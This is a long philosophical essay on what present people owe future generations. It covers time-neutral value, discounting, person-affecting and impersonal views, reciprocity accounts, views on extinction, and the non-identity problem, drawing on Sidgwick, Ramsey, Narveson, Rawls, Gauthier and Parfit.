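# Whether Future Generations Matter Apart from What Present People Gain: Impartiality, Non-Identity and the Question of Our Successors

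## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Intergenerational ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with what people alive now owe to people who will live later, and with whether it matters that there are later people at all. Philosophers discussed duties to the future in ancient times, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*. Three philosophers shaped much of the modern literature: Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian; John Rawls, who gave the first systematic account of such duties within a theory of justice; and Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher whose work defined most of the puzzles still studied today. Throughout the field, philosophers disagree about whether humanity's long-run future matters in its own right, or only through its effects on particular people or through what living people receive from it or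 care about in it.

One choice illustrates most of the dispute. A government can either conserve a natural resource or run it down. If it runs the resource down, everyone does slightly better for the next hundred years than they would have under conservation, but life after that is much worse, though still worth living. (This adapts Parfit's Depletion case, in which the good times last two centuries, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*.) In a second version, the living get the same slightly better century, but people lose interest in having children and freely stop. The last of them die old, and no one is left after the century ends.

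Most people think the policy in the first version is wrong. They disagree about the second, and even those who object to both often do so for quite different reasons. How much the welfare of later people counts is a separate question from whether it is any loss if later people never exist.

### Three ways the future could depend on us

Someone who thinks that the future matters only because of the present could mean that duties come from exchange, and that we owe something to those who have given us something. But people living in 2300 can do nothing for us. People whose lives never overlap do not cooperate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and the imbalance of power is permanent, since we can spoil their prospects and they can hardly affect ours. The usual fix is indirect reciprocity, which *Asymmetrical Reciprocity in Intergenerational Justice* describes as A giving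 to B and B giving "back" to C. We inherited a working world from people to whom we can give nothing back, so we give to those who come after us. The account needs to explain why owing something to one party should mean owing it to another. It also has trouble with the childless ending, in which there is no C.

The future might instead matter because we care about it. In *Why worry about future generations?*, Samuel Scheffler (2018) sorts attachment-based reasons into reasons of love, interest, valuation and reciprocity. By "reciprocity" he means mutual dependence rather than a debt passed down the generations. Later people depend on us, and the value of much that we do now depends on there being people later. Hilary Greaves, reviewing the book, contrasts it with the standard, broadly utilitarian account, which starts from the claim that everyone's welfare matters equally and concludes that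 future people ought to matter to us. Scheffler starts from the observation that they already do. His kind of account gives reasons to people who have the attachment, but it is less clear what it offers someone who doesn't care.

Elliott Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, defines the person-affecting restriction as the claim that one outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for some person. That person might live in any century, so on its face the restriction has nothing to do with the present.

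Indirect reciprocity, attachment and the person-affecting restriction can lead to different conclusions about the same case. Imagine a generation that inherited nothing worth having and feels nothing for its successors. It buries poison that will blind a particular child eighty years later. Suppose also, though this is a large assumption, that the same child would have existed anyway. Neither indirect reciprocity nor attachment gives grounds for complaint, but the person-affecting restriction allows the complaint that the poison is worse for the child. By contrast, people who love humanity have a reason to mind the childless ending, though it is hard to name any particular person for whom it is worse.

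Earlier writers divided the subject by moral theory. De-Shalit (1998), in *Future generations, obligations to*, set out three approaches. The utilitarian approach counts the interests of future people equally. The contractarian approach bases morality on the agreement of everyone affected, which leaves open whose views to consult when some of the parties don't exist yet. The communitarian approach, which is closely related to attachment, appeals to a sense of community that extends into the future. None of the three corresponds neatly to the person-affecting restriction, which is one reason the later debate needed new vocabulary.

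### Impartial, impersonal, person-affecting

Impartialism is the view that a being's welfare counts the same whoever it is and whenever it lives. "Welfare" here means how well a whole life goes for the one living it. Philosophers give it a number, called the welfare level, and a life with a level above zero is worth living. Nobody can measure welfare levels, but philosophers use them to keep track of who gains and who loses.

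If impartialism is true, the depletion policy cannot be excused on the ground that its victims live a long way off. Impartialism does not settle whether the childless ending is bad, because a person can weigh all actual lives equally and still deny that the absence of a further life is a loss. Counting that absence as a loss on grounds of welfare requires, at least on the usual assumptions, an impersonal view, on which one outcome can be better than another without being better for any particular person. The best known is the total view, on which an outcome is better if it contains a greater sum of welfare. *Population axiology*, Greaves's survey of the field, expresses this value as the number of people multiplied by their average welfare level. An impersonal view need not favour more people, however. Averagism is also impersonal, but it ranks outcomes by average welfare alone, so an extra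 happy person improves things only if she is happier than the existing average.

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Its strong version holds that far-future effects are the main determinant of which option is best. People often reach longtermism by combining the total view, or something close to it, with estimates of how many lives the future could hold, but it is a separate claim that depends on those estimates being high enough.

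On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse, or an act wrong, only if it is worse or bad for some particular person. Many such views combine the restriction quoted above with the claim that existing can't be better for a person than not existing, which Thornley calls Existence Anticomparativism. The argument for this claim is that if existing were better for her, not existing would have to be worse for her, and it is hard to see how anything could be worse for someone who never exists. Together, the two claims imply that adding a happy person without affecting anyone else does not make the outcome better.

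Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, has about the simplest case there could be. Nothing changes for anyone but Bobby.

| Option | Bobby's welfare level |
|---|---|
| Create Bobby | 100 |
| Create no one | no life |

On the total view, the top line is better by 100, which gives us some moral reason to create Bobby. Whether that reason amounts to a duty depends on the rest of one's ethics. On a person-affecting view, we may create him but need not. Thornley defines person-affecting views as those on which creating people with good lives is allowed but not obligatory when all else is equal.

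Presentism and necessitarianism reach the verdict for different reasons. Presentism (in population ethics) is the person-affecting view that counts only people who exist at the time of the choice, and Bobby doesn't exist yet. Necessitarianism counts only people who will exist whichever option we choose, and Bobby's existence depends on the choice. The two views differ over people who don't exist yet but will exist whatever we choose. For example, a stranger's child who will come into existence in three years, whatever I do today, counts for a necessitarian but not for a presentist.

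Neutrality about adding Bobby can be an axiological claim, about which outcomes are better, or a deontic claim, about what we must or may do. The philosopher John Broome showed, in an argument that Greaves reports, that neutrality cannot mean that the two lines of the table are equally good. If adding Bobby at level 100 is exactly as good as adding no one, and so is adding him at level 5, then adding him at 5 is exactly as good as adding him at 100, which is plainly false. We can avoid this result by stating neutrality as a claim about permission, as Thornley does, or by denying that the outcomes are comparable.

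If Bobby's level is instead −100, almost everyone thinks we must not create him. The procreation asymmetry is the claim that we must not create miserable people but need not create happy ones. A strict presentist or necessitarian cannot affirm both halves, because on their view Bobby's welfare does not count, whether his life would be good or terrible. Thornley calls these strict versions symmetric. Asymmetric versions count the bad lives of extra people without giving comparable weight to their good ones. This fits the common intuition better, but defenders must explain why good and bad lives should be treated differently.

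Replacing "create no one" in the table with "create Amy, at level 1" produces a different-people choice, meaning one that changes which individuals will ever exist. Narrow person-affecting views permit creating Amy in place of the better-off Bobby, while wide ones require creating Bobby. The case is a small example of the non-identity problem, the difficulty of explaining what is wrong with a choice that leads to worse lives when the people who live them would otherwise never have existed. Between 1976 and 1984, Parfit developed the argument that large policies such as depletion are choices of this kind.

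### Two uses of "person-affecting"

Writers use "person-affecting" in different senses. Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, a paper on what delays to space settlement would cost, describes a person-affecting utilitarian as someone whose obligations are primarily to people who exist and people who will come to exist. He adds in a footnote that it does not matter when a person lives, and that a past or future person could in principle be a proper object of concern. But any act with a significant effect on the future will very probably change which sperm meets which egg, so, fetuses and fertilised eggs aside, there will typically be no future person whom it makes better or worse off. A view that in principle covers all particular people is therefore, in practice, a view about the living.

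*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), which asks when it would be best to develop AI far more capable than humans, defines the person-affecting perspective in this narrowed sense, as one that considers the interests of existing people. It defines the impersonal perspective as one that also considers all possible future generations.

Some defenders of person-affecting views would not accept this shortcut, understandable as it is. Those who hold wide views typically pair the people who would live under one policy with the different people who would live under the other, and then require the better lives. On their view, future people still count even though the choice of policy affects which sperm and eggs meet, and so who is born. An argument that considers only the living therefore supports a conclusion about presentism, and extending it to person-affecting ethics in general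 takes further argument. Thornley notes that some philosophers also use the label "person-affecting" more broadly, for any view that satisfies the person-affecting restriction. This includes total utilitarianism, provided one thinks that existing can be better for a person than not existing.

### Which people, and what kind of being

"Identity" in the non-identity problem refers to which individuals exist, not to their species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange may have led to more than a million babies, most of whom would very likely not exist without it. Erasmus changed which people exist, but they are still human.

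Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, observes that people often talk of humanity as something that would stay the same even if different people replaced all of us. She compares it to a forest, which outlasts its trees so long as new ones grow. We can also imagine the converse. If everyone now alive moved their mind into a machine, and if people can survive such a move, which is open to doubt, *Homo sapiens* would end while the same individuals carried on.

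In this report, a successor is any population, biological or artificial, that carries on after *Homo sapiens* or in its place. Philosophers disagree about whether a given successor would still count as "humanity". For an impartialist who cares about welfare, whether a successor is biologically human does not matter in itself. It may matter to a philosopher who gives humanity final value, meaning value for its own sake. *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* distinguishes two reasons for preventing extinction, the welfare of future lives and the supposed value of humanity itself, and argues against views that add the second. The two can conflict. Finneron-Burns points out that drastic cuts in consumption might prolong humanity's existence while making its present members worse off.

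### What would be bad about extinction

*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, by the philosopher Émile P. Torres (2025), provides the most useful framework for thinking about the childless ending. It distinguishes Going Extinct, the process or event, from Being Extinct, the condition afterwards. The distinction parallels the one between dying and being dead, either of which a person can dread without dreading the other. Nearly everyone accepts that extinction would be bad at least insofar as it involved suffering or cut lives short against people's will, which Torres calls the consensus view. People disagree about whether extinction would be bad for any further reason.

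Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only insofar as the process of Going Extinct is bad. On these views, extinction is the catastrophe with the highest possible death toll, but it raises no moral problem of its own. Further-loss views hold that the state of Being Extinct is also bad, because of what will then never exist. Pro-extinctionists hold that Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist.

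Torres illustrates the split with a catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week. The three camps can mostly agree that it gets worse as the deaths increase, but they disagree about what happens when the last person dies. Equivalence theorists think the badness then stops increasing. Further-loss theorists think it increases sharply, and Parfit thought the difference between 99 and 100 per cent of humanity dying was far greater than the difference between peace and 99 per cent dying. Pro-extinctionists think the outcome starts to get better, though not necessarily good. Simon Knutsson, one of Torres's examples, thinks an empty world is the best possible one but declines to call it good. Most pro-extinctionists don't want anyone killed. David Benatar, the best known of them, accepts only what he calls a dying-extinction, in which people stop having children.

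Person-affecting views lead fairly naturally to equivalence, and Torres cites Jan Narveson, who saw nothing bad in people freely choosing to have no children even if the species ended as a result. Further-loss views are more varied. They include the total view, but also the view that extinction would leave the sciences unfinished, which doesn't depend on adding up anyone's welfare. Some concerns about attachment involve a further loss, such as the disappearance of much that we value. Others belong to Going Extinct, such as the despair of a last generation that knows it is the last. An equivalence theorist can give that despair full weight, as Torres, an equivalence theorist "with some qualifications", does.

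The childless ending separates the camps most clearly because it involves no violence, only the absence of future people. An equivalence theorist has no objection to it, while a further-loss theorist may think it among the worst things that could happen. Torres suggests that Sidgwick, in 1874, was probably the first to spell out this view.

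## Before 1976: time-neutral value, Narveson's objection and reciprocity between generations

Sidgwick came to the question of the far future through his search for moral principles that are self-evident without being empty. He published *The Methods of Ethics* in 1874 and kept revising it until he died in 1900. He thought that most of the moral truths philosophers had offered as obvious were either open to dispute or true only by definition, but he accepted a few, including one about time. In the seventh edition, Sidgwick (1907) held that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now."

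He applied this first within a single life. A person who takes a small pleasure today over a larger and equally certain one in ten years is making a mistake, because a pleasure's date alone is no reason to prefer it. Other differences between the two times can matter. The later pleasure may be less certain, or a week in ten years may matter more than a week now because the person will be better placed to enjoy it.

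Sidgwick extended the argument from one person to many by analogy. Just as one person's good is made up of the goods of different moments, the good of the world is made up of the goods of different individuals. He thought that "from the point of view of the Universe" no individual's good matters more than another's unless more good is likely to come of it. Later in the book he concluded that a utilitarian must care about posterity as much as about his contemporaries, because the time at which someone lives cannot affect the value of his happiness. He added a qualification that our effects on later people, and even their existence, are less certain.

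Sidgwick himself saw a gap in this argument. An egoist who claims that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe has to admit that anyone else's is equally good, but the argument does not refute an egoist who says only that he ought to pursue his own happiness. Similarly, Sidgwick has an answer to a generation whose members hold that later lives are worth less than theirs, but mostly not to one whose members hold only that they may look after themselves first.

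### The number of people, and a universal refusal to have children

Nothing so far implies that there ought to be later people. Sidgwick treated that as a further question, since we can influence how many people there will be. He assumed that the average human life contains more pleasure than pain, because most people, in most conditions, act as if death were one of the worst evils. He thought it clear that if extra people would not lower average happiness, utilitarians should want as many as possible. If they would lower it, he held that we must weigh what the extra people gain against what everyone else loses. On his view, population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as it can be.

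For example, ten million people at an average level of 10 have a total of 100 million, and fifteen million at an average of 8 have 120 million. Sidgwick's rule, which was later named the total view, favours the second population. He thought that earlier utilitarians had overlooked the point, and that Malthusian economists often assumed the best population was the one with the highest average. He conceded that the conclusion has "a certain air of absurdity", but blamed this on the false precision of the calculation.

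Sidgwick mentions extinction almost in passing, while discussing when a person may do what not everyone could do. His example is celibacy. A universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" for a utilitarian, yet any one person may choose to be childless, because there is no danger that too many others will do the same. So Sidgwick does not think that each of us has a duty to reproduce, though he condemns universal childlessness even if everyone chooses it freely.

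People who quote the line tend to leave out its conditions. Sidgwick made it depend on the common belief that human happiness is superior to that of other animals, and on his assumption that life is on balance pleasant. He counted the pleasure of any sentient being. On his account, the refusal is a crime because of the happiness that would be missing, and the human species matters only because it is the one best able to be happy.

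### Ramsey and the price of treating generations alike

In economics, Sidgwick's principle bears on how much of its income a nation should save. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who was then 25, took up this question in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (Ramsey 1928). He assumed that we do not discount later enjoyments merely because they are later. He called such discounting "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weakness of imagination. Economists now call it pure time preference, and it differs from discounting money. A pound next year is worth less than a pound today if today's pound can earn interest, and an extra pound adds less to a richer person's happiness, but neither fact makes that person's happiness count for less.

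Ramsey calculated the right amount of saving by comparing people's present enjoyment with the highest level they could ever reach, which he called Bliss. The amount saved, multiplied by the enjoyment that one more pound of spending would bring, should equal the gap between present enjoyment and Bliss. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave him a simple argument for this. If a community saves a pound less this year, it slightly delays its whole progress towards Bliss, and the enjoyment lost through the delay should equal the enjoyment gained by spending the pound.

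In Ramsey's illustration, a family has an income of £500 a year. If it spends £200 and saves £300, its enjoyment is 3 units, which is 5 below the Bliss level of 8. Spending an extra pound would add about one-sixtieth of a unit, and £300 multiplied by one-sixtieth is also 5, so the family should save £300. Ramsey admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest. His theory is therefore a demanding form of impartialism, but because he assumed a community that goes on for ever with constant numbers, it has no bearing on whether it would be bad for the community to end.

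Ramsey had taken a different view three years earlier, in a 1925 after-dinner talk to a Cambridge discussion society. He said that the world would one day cool and everything would die, but that this was so far off that "its present value at compound interest is almost nothing." In *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, Dasgupta (2023) considers whether Ramsey changed his mind or only presented a more respectable view in print. He prefers a third explanation, from the economist Ken-Ichi Akao, that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate and the article expressed the rate proper to public decisions. If Akao is right, Ramsey was comfortable with the gap that Sidgwick had left open.

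### One life against 21,000

Pure time preference compounds, so a rate that matters little over a few years matters a great deal over centuries. At 1 per cent a year, a life *t* years from now has a weight of 1 divided by 1.01 to the power *t*. One life today therefore counts for as much as 2.7 lives a century from now, 7.3 lives two centuries from now, and about 21,000 lives a thousand years from now. A policy that saved one person this year but caused 20,000 deaths in the year 3026 would count as an improvement, even if the deaths were certain and the victims valued their lives as much as we value ours.

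Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit attacked this kind of reasoning in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). They asked readers to imagine learning, just after turning twenty-one, that they must soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted a second helping of dessert. Hardly anyone would accept the lapse of two thousand years as an excuse. Cowen and Parfit then examined the reasons people give for discounting, such as that distant effects are less certain, that later people will probably be richer, or that we may favour our own children. Some of these are good reasons, but none concerns time itself, and none grows at a steady percentage a year. If uncertainty is the concern, we should discount for uncertainty directly, since nuclear waste, for example, may be as certain to leak in 500 years as in 50.

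Schmidt and Barrett (2023) say in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that most philosophers agree, but cite a few who don't. Mogensen develops one line of dissent in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, that we may weigh later people by how closely they are related to us.

In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, Kenneth Arrow (1995) agreed that the date of a person's life does not seem morally relevant, but he still rejected the conclusion. He imagined that the first generation of an unending series had a single chance to invest, and that each unit it gave up yielded a tiny benefit to every later generation. On that premise, the first generation ought to give more however much it had already given, short of everything, because its loss would be finite and the total gain infinite.

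Arrow knew that case was artificial, so he added a more ordinary one in which every generation can invest on the same terms. Without pure time preference, the best share of income to save is 1 divided by θ, where θ measures how fast extra income loses its value as people grow richer. In the estimates available to him, θ was 1.5 or less, so the best share was at least two-thirds. Arrow called this an "incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation" and concluded that the pure rate of time preference must be above zero. He very tentatively suggested about 1 per cent.

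This is a serious objection to Ramsey's position, but it supports the figure of 1 per cent rather weakly. Arrow granted that θ is hard to estimate well, and if θ were 3, the required saving would fall to a third of income with no discounting at all. A pure rate of 1 per cent also reduces the sacrifice only modestly. In the same model, if capital earns 4 per cent and θ is 1.5, it lowers the best savings share from two-thirds to a half. Lowering the share to a fifth would take a pure rate of 2.8 per cent, at which one life now outweighs nearly a trillion lives a thousand years from now.

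Cowen and Parfit diagnosed the problem of excessive sacrifice differently. If no generation has to give up two-thirds of its income, that is a limit on what morality can demand, and we can state it directly. A discount rate is a poor way to express that limit, because it also reduces the weight of deaths that we could prevent with almost no sacrifice. Arrow came close to the same thought at the end of his lecture, when he suggested that each generation may give its own welfare extra weight while treating all very distant generations alike. A constant rate of 1 per cent does not do this, since it makes one life 200 years away worth nearly 2,900 lives 1,000 years away. Arrow recovered something like a constant rate only by working out how successive generations would behave if each favoured itself and had to guess how much the next would save. That may well predict what people will do, but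 it is hard to read as a judgement that later lives are worth less.

Pure time preference also affects how we weigh the interests of people alive today. Because generations overlap, a rule that favours people born earlier favours the old over the young. *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) points out that, at 3 per cent a year and 25 years to a generation, the lifetime welfare of people over 50 counts for twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's. Few people who accept discounting the unborn would accept that. Conversely, Eden (2023) proves in *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate* that, on standard economic assumptions, caring more about the future means caring less about the elderly.

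### Narveson: making people happy, not making happy people

Sidgwick thought a missing happy life was the same kind of loss as a happy life cut down. The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson denied this, at first in defence of utilitarianism. Critics had objected that utilitarians must want as many children as possible, so long as the children would be more happy than not. Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, replied that this misunderstands utilitarian duties. On his reading of Bentham and Mill, the principle is that everyone should be as happy as possible, which covers how to treat each person there is but not how many people there should be. He held that whenever we have a duty, we must be able to name the people on whose account we have it.

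He set aside what he called indirect effects, such as a child delighting its parents or growing up to bring peace to the world. Those are reasons to have a child, but he asked whether the child's own happiness is also a reason. Suppose that nine people each have a happiness of 1, and a couple among them could have a child whose happiness would be 2. The average would rise from 1 to 1.1, but nobody would have become happier. The original nine would be as happy as before, and the child would have had no earlier time or alternative life in which it was less happy.

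Narveson compared the use of average happiness to a trick by the king of an imaginary country called Fervia. The king promises his people that the general happiness of the Fervians will soon rise, then annexes a city of very happy Martians, which raises the average without benefiting any of his original people.

Narveson's argument does not depend on when people live. He stated explicitly that a proper name refers to a person no matter when that person lives, so he could agree with Sidgwick that a future person's happiness counts as much as a present one's. They disagree about people who will exist only if we create them. Narveson's paper is therefore a much better guide to the dispute than the complaint that the future is too far away to matter.

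J. J. C. Smart, one of the few wholehearted utilitarians of the day, had admitted that he preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million equally happy beings, and that he did not know how to argue with anyone who felt otherwise. Narveson took this as a sign that there was nothing to argue about. He thought the size of population we prefer is a matter of taste, and that wanting more people in order to have more happiness amounts to going out of our way to create duties for ourselves. We ought to keep our promises, but it doesn't follow that we ought to make as many as we can.

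Narveson's comparison with promises probably assumes what it is meant to show. A promise matters because it gives somebody a claim, and few people think more promises make the world better. Sidgwick thought more happiness does make the world better, and he wanted that happiness, not the extra duties that come with extra people. Someone who agrees with him can accept everything Narveson says about promises and deny that happy lives are like them. A preference for Smart's larger universe is also an odd sort of taste, since the person who has it may never meet any of the additional million.

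Narveson's argument comes under most strain in the case of miserable children. He held that we have a duty not to have a child who would be wretched, for instance because of a painful inherited disease. He explained this partly by the logic of rules such as "if anyone is suffering, relieve it". We satisfy such a rule if we relieve the suffering or if nobody suffers, and we break it only if an actual person suffers and we fail to help. A couple who decline to have a happy child therefore fail nobody, while a couple who have a child in incurable pain fail that child.

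But Narveson applies different tests to the two children. He dismisses the happy child because being born has not made it happier than it was before. By that standard, being born does not make the wretched child any less happy either. He reaches his conclusion about the wretched child by dropping the comparison and asking only whether someone is suffering. If we may ask that, it is not clear why we may not also ask whether someone is enjoying life. A defender could answer that morality is about avoiding justified complaints, and that the wretched child has one, while neither the happy child nor the child who never exists can have any. The procreation asymmetry then follows, but little is left of the utilitarian idea that we should bring about as much good as possible.

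Put another way, the view counts people who will exist and ignores people who merely might. *The Morality of Causing People to Exist* describes how the view's verdict then keeps reversing. A couple may ignore the interests of a merely possible child who would be miserable, so they decide to have it. It is now a future child whose misery counts, so they ought to change their minds. Once they do, the child is merely possible again, and they may go ahead.

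Narveson (1973) returned to the subject in *Moral Problems of Population*, where he wrote, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome (2005) quotes this slogan as the best short statement of a common intuition, which he shares. If the slogan is right, the childless ending wrongs no one. Torres reports that Narveson saw no moral obligation to keep humanity going. Narveson could still object if the last generation suffered because there were no younger people to look after it, since the lack of children would then indirectly affect people who exist.

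Narveson later gave up utilitarianism but kept the conclusion. Looking back on these papers decades later, he wrote that people should by and large have children or not as it suits them. Others reject the asymmetry just as firmly. Pummer, in *Adding Happy People*, finds every defence of it inadequate and concludes that we have about as much reason to bring about trillions of happy lives as to prevent trillions of miserable ones.

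### What has posterity done for us?

Sidgwick and Narveson both start from welfare, and both hold that a person who will be born in 2300 whatever we do has a full claim on us. Other writers of the 1970s doubted even that. In January 1975 the economist Robert Heilbroner published an essay in the *New York Times Magazine* titled "What Has Posterity Ever Done for Me?" The question was an old joke, and Joseph Addison had printed a version in *The Spectator* in 1714. Heilbroner took it seriously because he could find no purely rational argument that would move someone who did not care whether humanity survived another thousand years. Such indifference still appalled him, and he rested his hopes on a feeling of responsibility more basic than calculation.

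The joke reflects a serious theory. David Hume, and Rawls after him, thought that questions of justice arise only when goods are moderately scarce, people are not wholly generous, and they are roughly equal in power, so that each has something to gain from the others' restraint. Later generations are not our equals in power. The political philosopher Brian Barry pointed out in the late 1970s that if justice requires rough equality, we can do future people no injustice. He took this as proof that the doctrine was wrong. The same reasoning would imply that a people strong enough to have nothing to fear from its neighbours could do them no injustice.

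Rawls did not accept the harsh conclusion either. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he asked what principles people would agree on if they did not know their place in society or which generation they belonged to. They do know that they are all contemporaries. Earlier generations have already saved for them or failed to, and nothing they agree on now can change that, so if they care only for themselves, they will vote to save nothing. Rawls therefore supposed that they represent family lines and care about at least their nearest descendants.

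With that assumption in place, they would choose what he called the just savings principle. Each generation weighs how much it would be fair to save for its children, at a given level of wealth, against what it would feel entitled to claim from its parents. Poor societies save little and richer ones save more. Once a society has secured just institutions, it must maintain them but need not accumulate more wealth. Rawls agreed with Sidgwick that a mere difference in date is no reason to prefer one generation to another. But he thought that adding up welfare could require poor early generations to sacrifice far too much for richer later ones, a concern close to Arrow's.

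Critics objected to the family lines because Rawls had otherwise forbidden the people in his thought experiment to take an interest in one another, so the concern for descendants seemed to assume the conclusion he wanted. Jane English argued in 1977 that he didn't need this concern, since the parties could choose the savings rule that they would want every earlier generation to have followed. Rawls adopted this version in 1993. Both versions deal with how much to pass on to people who will certainly exist. An essay from the Club of Amsterdam (2010) notes that his long book gives the subject only ten pages, and attributes the general neglect of it to an unstated belief that later people would be better off than we are. Someone who believes this would worry mainly about saving too much.

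### Fellowship that fades

Obligations may come from belonging to the same moral community. Martin Golding, in *Obligations to Future Generations* (1972), asked whether distant people belong to ours. We will never share a life with them, so their membership depends on whether we have enough in common with them to want for them what they will want for themselves. Golding thought this grows more doubtful the further ahead we look. We know roughly what our grandchildren will need, but people in a remote century may live under conditions and ideals that we cannot picture. He advised concentrating on the near generations and being wary of planning for the rest.

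John Passmore reached a similar conclusion by appealing to affection. *Man's Responsibility for Nature* (1974), an early work of environmental philosophy, describes a chain of love. We love our children and grandchildren, they will love theirs, and people also love forests, towns and sciences that they hope will outlast them. Passmore thought we should hand our immediate successors a world in better condition than we found it and leave them to do the same. He considered heroic sacrifice for the distant future unwise, given how little we know about what would help.

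Ignorance does limit what we can do for people in the year 3000. It is a weaker excuse for what we might do *to* them. We don't know what music they will like, or whether they will burn oil, but if they are flesh and blood then they will not want poison in their drinking water. Golding's argument has real force against ambitious attempts to design the future, and much less against carelessness with it. (If later people were so altered that our poisons did them no harm, that would be another matter.)

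### Gauthier's chain and the waste that leaks after 200 years

David Gauthier made the most determined attempt to explain obligations to future generations without relying on affection. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he tried to derive morality from bargains among people who each seek their own advantage, and such people seem to have no reason to bargain with the unborn. Gauthier answered that generations overlap. The old need the young to staff the hospitals and keep the economy running, and the young can refuse to cooperate if the old plan to leave them a ruined world. The young also know that when they are old they will need the help of people not yet born, so they have a reason to insist on an inheritance that they can pass on. No generation bargains with its remote descendants, but an unbroken series of bargains between overlapping generations connects them.

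The mechanism works fairly well for things that each generation hands on to the next. Suppose the old want to use up the last of the fertile soil. The young will have to farm it within a few years, so they object at once, while the old still need them.

Suppose a generation buries toxic waste in drums that will hold for 200 years. Cheap disposal benefits the people who bury it, their children and their grandchildren, all of whom will be dead before the first leak. The young therefore have no selfish reason to object. At 25 years to a generation, the leak comes about eight generations later, and none of the people it poisons will have been alive at the same time as anyone who agreed to the burial.

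Gauthier's defenders can argue that the people who suffer the leak will be angry with their parents, who will have foreseen this and made demands of their own parents, and so on back to the people who buried the drums. For that to work, each generation must know about the waste and expect the next one to punish it. But the victims would gain nothing by punishing their parents, who did not bury the drums. If they withhold their help, they are still poisoned, and they lose the benefits of cooperation as well. Their threat isn't credible, so it puts no pressure on earlier generations, and the first generation escapes punishment if nobody can retrieve the waste. The argument works better if each generation could dig up the drums at modest cost, because the old would then be handing over a burden that the young could refuse to accept.

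Arrow made a related point about climate policy. Only the present generation makes the decision, so we cannot think of it, even in principle, as the result of a social contract. Arrow also noticed that rules on nuclear waste require the chance of rupture to be very small over the next ten thousand years. Regulators who discounted deaths at even a modest rate would give almost no weight to anything beyond the first few centuries. So official practice, at least on nuclear waste, looks closer to Sidgwick's view than to Gauthier's.

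### Paying the past by giving to the future

Indirect reciprocity, in which we repay our predecessors by giving to those who come next, is a less demanding way to save the idea of exchange. The French politician Léon Bourgeois built a political doctrine on it in the 1890s. It answers the question in Heilbroner's title, because our debt comes from what our predecessors did for us, and posterity needn't have done anything.

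Unlike Gauthier's bargain, the debt does not depend on what the recipients can threaten. It could therefore make burying the waste wrong, because we received habitable land and must leave habitable land to others. Whether it does depends on whom we owe and how we measure what we leave them. If we owe only the next generation, we have met our debt to our children, who will have clean water throughout their lives. If we owe all later generations but count the inheritance as a single sum, a richer economy and better medicine might offset the poison, and a generation that gives more than it got would be free to poison someone. To rule that out, we would have to say that benefits to other people cannot make up for certain harms. That principle is plausible, but it is about harm, and the idea of repayment does not support it.

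The size of the debt is also a problem, because a generation that inherited little owes little, and the first generation owed nothing. If our ancestors had left us leaking drums of their own, we might seem entitled to leave as many. Barry questioned whether there is a debt at all. He could not see that someone who accepts a toffee apple, offered out of the blue, acquires even the slightest obligation to hand out toffee apples to others. We never asked for our inheritance and could hardly have refused it. People do feel grateful for it, and gratitude can make them want to pass something on. But showing that the ungrateful also owe a debt requires a further premise, perhaps that it is unfair to enjoy the benefits of a practice without keeping it up. That premise is plausible for people who share in a practice, but someone born in 200 years may share no practice with us, even if they use the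 same groundwater.

Sidgwick and Narveson do not have this problem with the drums. Sidgwick holds that pain in 200 years is as bad as pain now. For Narveson, we have failed each person who will suffer because of what we did. He only has to assume that the same people would have been born, and would have been healthy, if we had disposed of the waste properly.

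## 1976 to 1984: the non-identity problem

Narveson can condemn burying the drums only if the people the leak poisons would have been born whatever we did with the waste. Between 1976 and 1984 several philosophers pointed out that this is almost certainly false for any large policy.

Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), illustrated the problem by comparing two nuclear accidents. In one, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of buried waste, and two centuries later it leaks and kills thousands of people. Parfit assumes that the same people would have been born if the technician had done his job, so his laziness was worse for them. In the other, a community chooses between two energy policies. The risky policy gives everyone a somewhat higher standard of living for two centuries and then causes a similar disaster. But energy policy affects how people work, travel and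 spend their evenings, and therefore which children they have. If the community had chosen the safe policy, the victims would never have existed. As long as their lives were worth living despite the disaster, the risky policy was not worse for them.

Parfit was sure that there is some objection to the risky policy, and he was inclined to think it as strong as the objection to the technician's laziness. But it is hard to say what the objection to the policy is.

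### Parfit, Schwartz, Adams and Kavka

The basic idea is at least as old as Leibniz, who used it to answer people angry with God for letting Adam and Eve's sin spoil the lives of their descendants. Without the sin, different people would have married and had different children, so those who complain would not exist. He compared them to a man who resents his father for marrying a lower-born wife and forgets that, with another wife, his father would have had a different child. Adams (1979) used the argument for the same purpose in *Existence, Self-Interest, and the Problem of Evil*. His own parents would probably never have met without the First World War. He argued that if our lives are worth living on the whole, God did not wrong us by permitting the past evils to which we owe our existence, though he did not think this a complete defence of God.

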